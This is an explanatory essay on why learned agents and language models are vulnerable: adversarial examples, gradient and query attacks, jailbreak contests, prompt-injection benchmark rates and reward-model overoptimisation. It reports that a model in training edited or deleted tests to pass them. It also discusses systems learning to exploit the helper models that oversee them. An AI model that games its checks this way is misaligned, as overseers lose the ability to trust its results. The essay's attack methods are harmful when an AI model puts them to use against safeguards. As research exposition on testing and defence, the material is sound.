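In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave 10,000 images of random noise to a network that classified handwritten digits. The network had been trained only on images of digits, so it had never learned that an image might not contain one. For 98.35% of the noise images, it gave more than half its probability to a single digit, and its average confidence in these mistakes was 92.8%.

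But attackers can also make networks fail very close to the training data. In the same study, Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel of real digit images by 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, choosing the direction of each change to do the most harm. People could still read the digits, but the network got 89.4% of them wrong. Training on randomly altered copies made almost no difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for the two methods they tried. This suggested that a lack of examples near the originals was not the only problem, and that the direction of the changes needed its own explanation.

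### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are sensitive because they add up a great many small effects. Take a linear score, such as a spam filter's total or a simplified obstacle detector:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

Each input $x_i$, perhaps the brightness of one pixel, has a weight $w_i$, and the agent acts if the score is above zero. Suppose there are $n = 1{,}000$ inputs, every weight is either $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, and the attacker may change each input by $\delta = 0.01$. He raises the inputs with negative weights and lowers those with positive weights, so every change pushes the score down:

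$$\text{chosen shift} = n \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 1.0$$

If he picks the directions by tossing a coin, most of the changes cancel. The average shift is zero, and its typical size, measured by the standard deviation, grows only with the square root of $n$:

$$\text{typical random shift} = \sqrt{n} \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.03$$

An input that scores 0.5 is safe from the random changes, but the chosen changes lower its score to $-0.5$. The two altered inputs are equally far from the original and may look equally unfamiliar. Random changes would shift the score by 0.1 or more in the attacker's direction only about once in a thousand attempts. The gap between chosen and random shifts widens as the number of values in the input grows. With 100,000 values, the chosen changes shift the score by 100, while random changes typically shift it by only about 0.3.

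The attacker doesn't need perfect knowledge of the weights. If he gets 60% of the directions right, 600 changes help him and 400 work against him. The resulting shift of 0.2 is still six times the typical random shift. He can therefore work out his changes on a similar agent of his own and use them against one he has never examined. Researchers make a related comparison in games by testing an agent against an opponent trained to beat it and against opponents that move at random or stand still.

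Designers build many neural networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated a network as linear near each image. They calculated how its error would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, then moved every pixel by the same amount, up or down, whichever would increase the error. This single step produced the 89.4% error rate. On a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

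Agents are sensitive in the same way. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the method to policies that had learned to play four Atari games. Changes of 0.001, again on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, often cut the policy's score by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image can't record so small a change, and Huang and colleagues made it after the picture had left the game. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the policy is sensitive than that somebody could attack it through the screen. When the attacker was instead allowed large changes to a few pixels, he could draw a false ball in Pong, and the policy moved towards it and lost the point.

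*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted". Sotoudeh and Thakur later used their exact method on the neighbourhoods of test images and reported that a fundamental assumption of the explanation was false on several networks. They also found that networks trained with one protective method were much closer to linear in practice than unprotected ones, which counts against the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. The argument that many small effects add up still holds, because it requires only that the calculated directions remain mostly right over the distance the attacker moves, and the success of the one-step attack suggests that they often do. But it doesn't explain why training gives so much weight to details that people ignore.

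### Features that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answered that those details are useful. Training rewards accuracy, so a network uses any pattern that helps it predict the label, whether or not a person could see it. Suppose a faint cloth texture appears in most of the delivery robot's training pictures of pedestrians and in few of its other pictures. The robot's camera software may learn to rely on that texture, and an attacker could print it on a litter bin to make the software mistake the bin for a pedestrian.

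For two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average. It is also fragile, or "non-robust", if an attacker's small changes can reverse that agreement:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \mathbb{E}\,[\,\min_{x'} y f(x')\,] < 0$$

The minimum covers every altered input $x'$ that the attacker may produce from $x$.

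The main experiment used a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The researchers altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified it, then gave it the false label. For example, they labelled an altered picture of a dog "cat", although any person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested the network on normal pictures with correct labels. When they chose the false labels at random, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

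In a stricter version, each class had one fixed wrong label, so all dogs, for instance, were labelled as cats. A network that learned the visible shapes would then label real dogs as cats and score worse than guessing. The new network still scored 43.7%, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help to identify unaltered pictures.

This also explains why one attack often works on several networks, since networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned the most from these pictures were also fooled most often by attacks made against the original network.

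Later work disputes what the fragile features are and how much they explain. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the idea that the fragile features are as useful as natural ones, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations of images from them alone.

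Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that other causes might exist, and cited adversarial examples that another researcher had built without using such features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues measured how common such examples are in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). They trained four more copies of the victim network from different random starting points. If an altered picture also changed the copies' answers, they assumed it exploited patterns in the data. If it changed only the victim's answer, they called it an adversarial bug, meaning that it exploited a blind spot in one particular set of weights.

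When Crawford and colleagues applied the random crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training, pictures from a standard attack kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Pictures built to fool only one network kept it 3.9% of the time, and the victim returned to the correct answer for 85.7% of them. A sizeable share of successful attacks exploited bugs when the attacker could make only very small changes, but most used patterns in the data when larger changes were allowed. Crawford and colleagues suspect that real attacks lie on a spectrum between these two kinds. Their test assumes that retrained copies learn much the same thing, which may not hold for every kind of network.

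The rival explanations are therefore largely compatible. Missing data leaves behaviour undetermined, many small effects add up to make a chosen change powerful, and the attacker is often changing fragile features. Different networks can share these features, so an attacker can look for them using his own network and similar data. To find a bug specific to one network, he needs the victim's exact weights or many trials against it. Identical robots in a fleet also share such bugs, so a bug found in one should work on the others.

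These experiments explain mistakes about what is in a picture, so they don't apply to the accomplice on the pavement.

### One mistake leads to another

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so one mistake can make further mistakes more likely. Suppose a delivery robot learned to steer from recordings of a skilled human operator who always kept to the middle of the pavement. If the robot steers slightly wrong and drifts towards the kerb, it becomes more likely to steer wrong again, because the recordings contain hardly any views from the kerb. This resembles a weird machine, in that rules made for one set of states keep operating in another.

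Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave this effect a mathematical form in 2010, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's actions. Let $T$ be the number of steps in a task and let each step cost between 0 and 1, so that a run can cost at most $T$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of situations in which the learner $\hat{\pi}$ chooses a different action from the expert $\pi^*$, measured on situations that the expert visits. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, then

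$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same situations the expert would be in, so $\varepsilon$ is its chance of erring at each step. Over $T$ steps, the probability of a first mistake is therefore at most $T\varepsilon$. After that mistake, nothing is known about the learner's behaviour, so every remaining step may go wrong, for a total of at most $T$ mistakes. Multiplying the two gives a bound of $T^2\varepsilon$.

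With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound is $T^2\varepsilon = 100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$ bad steps. That is every step in the run, so the bound guarantees nothing here. If mistakes had no effect on later situations, the robot would average one bad step per run. The bound is only an upper limit, and the actual number can be lower even when mistakes do affect later situations. A robot that errs with a probability of exactly 1% at each step and never recovers spends about 37 of the 100 steps lost on average.

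The harm a mistake does depends largely on whether the agent can recover. Suppose the robot errs in 1% of the situations it meets ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), including those near the kerb, and needs at most $u$ steps to get back on course after each mistake. Over a run of $T$ steps, it then loses at most $uT\varepsilon$ steps on average, which is five steps for $u = 5$ and $T = 100$. Recordings of an operator steering back from the kerb would help because they supply examples from the places the robot's mistakes lead to.

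The bound also assumes that nobody is interfering. Because $\varepsilon$ is an average over the expert's normal situations, it doesn't measure how often the robot errs when an attacker picks the situation. An attacker who can cause a mistake at step 1 may not need to do anything more, since the robot's own actions can then take it further from the situations it learned from. Huang and colleagues measured scores over whole games, so their results include both the wrong moves caused directly by altered pictures and the effects of those moves later in the game.

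### Does greater capability remove weaknesses?

Greater accuracy doesn't by itself make an agent harder to attack. Ilyas and colleagues argue that some of a network's accuracy comes from features that an attacker can reverse. New abilities can also enlarge $A$, the set of situations that an attacker can bring about. Suppose the developer upgrades the delivery robot so that it recognises mannequins and asks people to step aside. A mannequin no longer fools the robot, but it now listens to replies, so a passer-by can falsely tell it that the street is closed.

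Some abilities that make language-model agents more useful also expose them to attack. In 2025, Kumar, Roh and colleagues planted decoy puzzles that slowed down models that reason at length, but would not have slowed a model that answered at once. Microsoft's 2026 list of failures includes malicious tool descriptions, which can mislead only an agent able to pick up new tools.

Crawford and colleagues' 2026 experiments show that defending a network against one weakness can leave it open to another. Networks trained on attacked pictures (adversarial training) resisted small alterations well, including those that exploit bugs. When the changes reached 32 brightness levels out of 255, attackers succeeded mainly by manipulating patterns in the data. A different training method, which favours networks that small changes to their weights hardly affect, protected specifically against attacks that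 exploit bugs.

Ilyas and colleagues had tried rebuilding the training pictures to keep only the features used by an attack-resistant network. Crawford and colleagues also re-examined this remedy and found that fragile features remained in the rebuilt pictures. When attacks could change pictures by up to 8 brightness levels, a network given ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures classified only 2.0% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 61.6% for a network adversarially trained on the originals.

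Moving a weakness may still be an improvement. Fewer people will manage an attack if it now requires a change large enough for a passer-by to notice, or a lie that the robot can check against a map. The evidence also doesn't show that the number of weaknesses stays constant as agents improve. Crawford and colleagues varied the training method of small image classifiers, not the general ability of an agent. Their results and the language-model cases make it unsafe to assume that a more capable agent is harder to defeat, but they don't measure how the difficulty changes with capability.

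Dullien's table-based server shows that a developer can sometimes rule out a whole class of attacks. His proof relied on an exact definition of what the server should do and on a program simple enough to analyse completely. To get the same assurance for a delivery robot, a developer would first have to define the right action for every situation somebody might stage on a pavement.

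## How weaknesses are found

Someone who wants to stop the delivery robot can arrive at the mannequin by trial and error. He can put a traffic cone in its path and watch it steer round, hang a coat on a pole and see it slow for a second, then try something closer to a person. Most methods of finding weaknesses work this way. They propose a situation, observe the victim, score the damage, revise the proposal, and repeat. The attacker wants the situation $x$ in $A$ with the largest loss $\ell(\pi, x)$, and the methods differ mainly in how much he learns from each trial.

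A graded score, such as the number of seconds the robot hesitates, is much more useful than a count of lost parcels, which stays at 0 until an attack works and so can't show whether the search is getting closer. Uesato and colleagues had a graded score when they searched for situations that make a humanoid fall, because their second network estimated the probability of a fall.

### Following the gradient

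An attacker who has a learned policy's weights can calculate which changes will do damage. The gradient $\nabla_x \ell(\pi, x)$ has one entry for each number in the input, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues used the signs of these entries to make a single large change. The projected-gradient method makes many small ones:

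$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_A\big(x_t + \eta \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(\pi, x_t))\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input after $t$ rounds, $\eta$ is the step size, and the sign function turns each entry of the gradient into $+1$ or $-1$ (or 0 if the entry is 0). The projection $\Pi_A$ replaces the result with the nearest input the attacker can produce. Suppose a pixel starts at a brightness of 0.50, the attacker may change it by at most 0.03, and $\eta$ is 0.01. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel goes to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. The next step would take it to 0.54, but the projection returns it to 0.53. If the gradient turns negative along the way, the next step lowers the pixel again. An attack that takes a single large step can't make this correction.

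A gradient search can get stuck at an input where every small change lowers the loss, even though a distant input would do more damage, so attackers usually restart it from several random points. The search also needs a gradient that isn't zero. The rule "stop if a person is within a metre" gives the same action at 3 metres as at 2.9, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. In text, there is no word halfway between two others, so an attacker can use the gradient to shortlist replacement words but then has to test them.

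A failed gradient search is weak evidence that a policy is safe, because training can make gradients less useful for finding a weakness without removing it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) cites a 2017 experiment in which networks trained on slightly altered examples resisted the usual gradient attacks in a tiny region around each input, but examples made on a different network still fooled them.

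### Asking the victim

If the internals are hidden, the attacker can estimate the gradient from the victim's answers. He raises one input number by a small amount $h$ and sees how much the score $s$ changes:

$$g_i \approx \frac{s(x + h e_i) - s(x)}{h}$$

The symbol $e_i$ means that only the $i$-th number changes. An input of 1,000 numbers needs 1,001 queries for one step, so attackers often change many numbers at once in random directions and accept a rougher estimate of the gradient. They can also search without gradients by keeping the most damaging inputs and varying those, as Shumailov and colleagues did when searching for energy-draining inputs.

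An attacker can sometimes observe only the agent's final action, such as whether a robot stops. The attacker then takes one input that makes the robot stop and one that doesn't, tests the midpoint between them, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats. Ten queries locate the boundary between stopping and not stopping to within about a thousandth of the original distance. The attacker can then move along this boundary towards an input that is easier to stage or less conspicuous.

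People can also find weaknesses by trial and error. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and language models rewrote statements to change whether a classifier judged them truthful or deceptive. The 267 successful attacks took people 3.34 attempts on average and language models 2.02, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the people's successful attacks, the classifier's confidence fell with each attempt. Attackers who can see the confidence score can tell they are making progress before the verdict changes, which gives developers a good reason to hide the score.

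### Practising on a substitute

Querying the target costs money and may attract attention, so an attacker may prefer to search for weaknesses in a similar system of his own and then use what he finds against the target. This often works because networks trained on similar data tend to share fragile features. *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes openly published language models as testing grounds where nobody can detect or ban the attacker.

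An opponent trained to beat one program can help find weaknesses in others, even if it rarely beats them. FAR.AI's researchers used reinforcement learning to train an opponent to beat KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go. Without any changes, the same opponent won about 3% of its games against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. If games were independent, it would have an even chance of winning at least one in 23. A Go player on the team adapted the opponent's strategy and, after a few games of trial and error, was beating Leela Zero frequently.

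### Fuzzing

Programmers have long looked for faults in ordinary software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and recording the crashes. Many fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input reaches, and keep the inputs that reach new parts to alter further. Fuzzing suits faults like the Ariane 5 conversion error, because a shutdown is easy to detect.

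Agents are harder to fuzz than ordinary programs because many of their failures don't trigger an error. When a robot is stuck waiting in front of a mannequin, its software hasn't crashed, so the tester has to define failure another way, such as ten minutes without progress. Tracking which code runs is also less informative for a neural network, which runs much the same calculations on every input. A tester can instead compare the agent's actions in situations that should produce the same action, such as the same street in sun and in rain, and investigate any differences.

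### People and models as searchers

Unlike a search that makes random changes, a person can guess at a weakness by thinking about what a rule is for. AI Frontiers describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, tested filters meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In automated tests the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, and an earlier prototype had withstood thousands of hours of human attack. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version in February 2025. After five days, four participants had passed all eight levels, one of them with a single method that worked on every question.

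AI Frontiers also describes a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2024, in which participants broke 23 of 25 models. The other two were Gray Swan's own prototypes. A co-founder of Gray Swan co-wrote the article, so an independent contest would be better evidence for those two defences. This conflict of interest casts less doubt on the result for the other 23 models.

Human testers are slow and expensive, and developers now use models for much of the probing. For its 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had an investigator model run about 3,200 simulated sessions with each model it compared. A separate judge model scored the behaviour on several dozen dimensions. People still wrote most of the roughly 1,600 scenario descriptions, so the search covered many variations on situations somebody had already thought of.

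A model-driven search also depends on the judge that scores its attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), Feng, Liu and colleagues gave an attacker 1,000 attempts at each harmful request and scored the results with two judges. Random changes to letters and capitalization succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 97.6% of requests according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other. A search that keeps whatever the judge scores highly will keep attempts wrongly scored as successes along with real failures of the target model.

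### What repetition does

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$P(N) = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If each attempt independently has probability $p = 0.001$ of triggering a weakness, the chance of finding it is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 99.3% after 5,000. A tester would probably miss it in a hundred attempts, but an attacker who can automate several thousand is almost certain to find it.

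The attempts are often not independent. If the victim always responds to an input in the same way, sending that input 1,000 times is no better than sending it once. An attacker does better than the formula predicts if he learns from his failures, and worse if the defender notices them and blocks his account. Targets also differ. Suppose one robot in ten fails on 1% of attempts and the other nine never fail. The average success rate per attempt is still 0.001, so the formula predicts that 1,000 attempts on every robot will stop 63% of them, but the attacker stops only the vulnerable 10%.

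Feng and colleagues turned this variation into a formula. They let each request have its own success probability, drawn from a flexible family of curves called the beta distribution. The share of requests that have resisted every attempt then falls roughly as a power of $N$:

$$1 - P(N) \approx C N^{-\alpha}$$

The constants $C$ and $\alpha$ describe how the probabilities are spread across requests. Early attempts succeed on the easy requests and leave the difficult ones, so each further attempt adds fewer successes than the one before.

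Testers can also underestimate how often repeated attempts will succeed. If they estimate a separate probability for each request from 100 trials, every request with no successes gets a probability of zero, although some would succeed with more attempts. Across Feng and colleagues' experiments, this method's predictions of the success rate at 1,000 attempts were off by 12 percentage points on average, and mostly too low. Their own method was off by 1.7 points. The measured rates ranged from 72% to 100%, on models that were already old in 2026.

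The number of attempts can change which attack looks more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than a trained attack model on one attempt but better by the fifteenth. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) criticizes the usual success rate for counting a success on the last permitted query the same as one on the first, and proposes giving slower successes less credit. That makes sense for comparing the efficiency of attacks, but a developer who faces a patient attacker still needs to know how the chance of success grows with the number of attempts.

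Published tests of prompt injection now include some of those figures. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. The technology site VentureBeat reports on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for two later models on another benchmark. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the independence formula to the single-attempt rate.

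| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| | | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, later benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, later benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

Success grows with repetition in every row, but more slowly than the formula predicts, which is expected if some targets are much harder than others. For Opus 4.5, the share of targets on which every attempt had failed fell from 66.4% after 10 attempts to 37% after 100. If it fell by the same factor again, it would be about 21% after 1,000. This extrapolation rests on only two measurements, but it suggests that success may be well short of near-certain even after that many attempts.

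The tests differ, so models can be compared only on the two rows for the later benchmark. Those rows show an improvement, but the gap between developers on that benchmark is larger. Attackers succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20% of the time.

In some tests, every attack failed. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 in Anthropic's own browser software failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers can stage, the true success rate could still be about 2%. Results also depend on the attacker. When Anthropic later tested Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, VentureBeat reports, an automated attacker that adapted to the model succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without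 safeguards and 2.09% with them. The models and probably the attacks were different, so this doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had the same weakness, but it does show that coding environments aren't inherently safe.

### Training as an unintended search

A search for weaknesses doesn't need an attacker. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is the same loop of proposing, observing, scoring and revising, with the reward model in place of the victim. Training favours answers that score highly, whether because they are good or because the reward model misjudges them.

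A reward model's accuracy on average doesn't help much if its worst-case loss is high. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimisation can concentrate on the answers that the model scores far too highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model to supply the "true" scores instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimised against a proxy and recorded how the true score changed. In the simpler of their two methods, best-of-$n$, the language model generates $n$ answers and the researchers keep the one that the proxy scores highest.

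They measured how far this selection moves the answers from the starting policy with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-$n$, with natural logarithms,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward follows

$$R(d) = d(a - bd)$$

where the starting policy's average is zero and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ as an illustration. The true reward rises to a peak of 1 at $d = 2$, returns to zero at $d = 4$, and is negative after that. The peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. The return to zero corresponds to the best of about 24 million, and at that point all the selection has gained nothing. The proxy's score gives no warning, because it is the thing being maximised.

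Gao and colleagues found the formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by a slightly different formula, $R(d) = d(a - b \log d)$. Larger proxies and more comparison data both reduced the damage.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Random error in the proxy can't explain it. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same spread, half of any gain in the proxy score is noise and half is real, so the true reward keeps rising. But if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. That is a weakness in the sense used here, and the optimisation finds it without anyone intending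 it to.

The 2022 experiments did not settle how much a larger language model would worsen the problem. Gao and colleagues compared language models of two sizes, which over-optimised by about the same amount. They warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. Performance followed the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. The search therefore continues without a reward model, because the comparisons are still an imperfect record of what people want.

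Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more data would help. They derived a limit on the achievable gain in true reward that grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. If $K$ is below $\log M$, the developer can usefully optimise further. Beyond that point, further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy: to double $\sqrt{\log M}$, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

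Aouad and colleagues tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and proxies of three sizes. Their formula fitted the peak true reward far better than growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ without the square root fitted about as well, so the square root is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. They also used a large reward model in place of people, and they selected among existing answers instead of training a new policy.

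Real training runs show related behaviour. Anthropic used models to summarise about one and a half million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training. In some, the model edited or deleted tests to pass them, or tried to satisfy inferred grading criteria instead of doing the task. Writing an answer to suit the grader exploits its weakness, while editing a test is tampering with the grader, and training that rewards passing can reinforce either behaviour.

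### FAR.AI's argument about helper models

FAR.AI based a wider argument about AI safety on this effect. Most plans for making an advanced AI system safe use helper models, such as reward models, to train or check the main system. FAR.AI argues that practically all current machine-learning systems have weaknesses that a moderately resourced attacker can find. If the helper models also have these weaknesses, training may teach the main system to exploit the helpers, and it can end up pursuing goals its developers did not want.

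FAR.AI rates the risk of a main system exploiting its helper by the main system's ability and incentive to do so. It considers the risk high for reward models and for AI-assisted oversight, where the main system learns to maximise the helper's score. It rates the risk low to medium for training by imitation, because copying demonstrations gives the system little incentive to mislead anyone, though it also limits the system to roughly human performance. Auditing tools get the same rating because the main system doesn't train on their verdicts. These ratings are subjective judgments.

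An audit can still turn into a search for a system that passes if the developer keeps repeating it. Most companies would adjust the training and check again rather than scrap an expensive system after one failed check. If an unsafe system had a 5% chance of passing each check, and the checks were independent, it would have a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20.

The reward-model experiments support the claim that a flawed helper leads to bad outputs, but they don't establish that bad outputs make a system dangerous. FAR.AI's own example weakens its case. In it, a self-driving car's reward model gives 1 point for arriving, 3 for circling the block when it sees certain stickers on road signs, and $-10$ for crashing. The car that learns from this model has an annoying flaw but still avoids crashes. The danger depends on whether the helper's errors include a dangerous one that the system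 can find during training.

Developers can also stop training near the peak of the true reward, or collect fresh human judgments and retrain the helper during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $b\,d \log k$ to the final true reward under reinforcement learning, if $a$ and $b$ stayed the same. FAR.AI replies that the main system may find new weaknesses faster than people can correct them, and that people make mistakes too. In one well-known case, a system learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't. The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a helper's score after heavy optimisation, but it doesn't show that every plan with a vulnerable helper will fail.

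FAR.AI worries less about weaknesses in the main system. It claims that a system with the right goals need not be dangerous even if others can exploit it, especially if it can improve itself and repair the fault. It is right that an exploitable system need not be dangerous. The delivery robot has a harmless goal, and someone who exploits its rule with a mannequin can at worst delay parcels.

But the same FAR.AI post gives a 35% probability that nobody will ever solve the problem of adversarial attack. In that scenario, it describes a capable, well-meaning system with more authority that hostile states trick into acting against the people it serves. Good goals don't prevent this, because the attacker exploits the system's mistakes about its situation. Self-repair helps only if the system finds the weakness before an attacker does. The system would have an advantage, since it could follow gradients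 through its own weights while outsiders could only send queries. But like any defender, it would have to find every weakness that could lead to serious harm.

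## Opponents that steer an agent into losing positions

A robot with a better rule could steer around a mannequin, which stays where it is put, but a human accomplice can step back in front of the robot each time it turns. The accomplice's way of responding to the robot is also a policy, and he can improve it with practice. Researchers call a policy adversarial if someone chose it to make a particular victim fail in a shared environment.

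This attacker has less power than the one in the Atari experiments, where Huang and colleagues altered the game's images before they reached the policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Policies* that an attacker usually can't do that. A pedestrian can affect what a car's camera records by moving, but can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A trader can send orders that show up in a rival program's data feed, but can't alter anyone else's orders. Gleave and colleagues asked whether acting in the shared environment would be enough to make an agent fail.

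### A two-player game with one learner

When two players learn at the same time, each faces an opponent that keeps changing. An attacker avoids this problem if the victim's policy is fixed, because the attacker can then treat the victim as part of the environment. Victims' policies are often fixed, since developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it.

Let $s$ be the current state of the game, $a$ the attacker's action and $b$ the victim's action. The rules of the game give the probability $T(s' \mid s, a, b)$ that the next state is $s'$. The victim chooses $b$ with probability $\pi_\nu(b \mid s)$. The attacker therefore faces the transition rule

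$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_\nu(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

The sum covers every action the victim might take, weighted by its probability. The left side therefore contains only a state, the attacker's action and the probabilities of what follows, which makes the attacker's task an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem.

Suppose the robot turns left 70% of the time when it meets the accomplice and right 30% of the time. If he steps to the robot's left, he blocks it with probability 0.7, and if he steps to its right, with probability 0.3. He can learn these numbers by counting, without knowing anything about the robot's software. The attacker then looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

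$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R_\alpha(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

$R_\alpha$ is the attacker's reward, for example 1 for a failed delivery, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes earlier rewards count more. If the robot remembers earlier encounters, its memory is also part of $s$, even though the attacker can't see it. If the robot keeps learning, $\pi_\nu$ changes, and what the accomplice has learned about the robot may no longer apply.

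The set $A$ in the worst-case formula now contains every way an opponent can act in the shared environment. Training an attacker finds one damaging way to act, so the attacker's success shows only that the worst case is at least that bad.

### Winning from the ground

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots in four two-player games. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend simulates a football penalty. In the two sumo games, a player wins by staying up after its opponent has fallen. One sumo game uses humanoid bodies and the other uses four-legged "ants". Each robot observes the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

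Another team had already trained the victims by self-play, in which an agent practises against copies of itself or, as here, older versions of its opponent. Self-play should make an agent hard to exploit, because each side learns to counter the other's tricks. The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps, while the attackers trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many. The attackers could observe what the victims did but couldn't inspect their networks, and they received a reward only at the end of each game. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

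In You Shall Not Pass, the trained blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without the two touching. The goalkeeper in Kick and Defend never stood up either. A sumo wrestler that falls loses at once, so the humanoid wrestler learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the kneeling wrestler won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents did.

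The adversarial blocker beat the runner through what the runner saw, not by lying in its way. Gleave and colleagues tested this by replacing the runner's reading of its opponent's position with a constant value, a typical starting position, so that the runner could no longer see what the blocker was doing. The blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%, but it won 99% of games against the adversarial one.

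The attack worked poorly on the ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of the numbers the victim observes. The opponent's joint positions supplied 24 of these numbers in humanoid sumo but only 15 in ant sumo, which fits the argument that many small effects add up. But a comparison of two kinds of body is weak evidence, and a four-legged body is probably harder to topple anyway.

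### Strange opponents that did little harm

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar opponent would make the victims lose, since the victims had learned against opponents that ran, kicked and blocked. They tried two opponents that had not been trained to attack, one that moved at random and one that applied no force to its joints. Each won less than 1% of games in sumo and in You Shall Not Pass.

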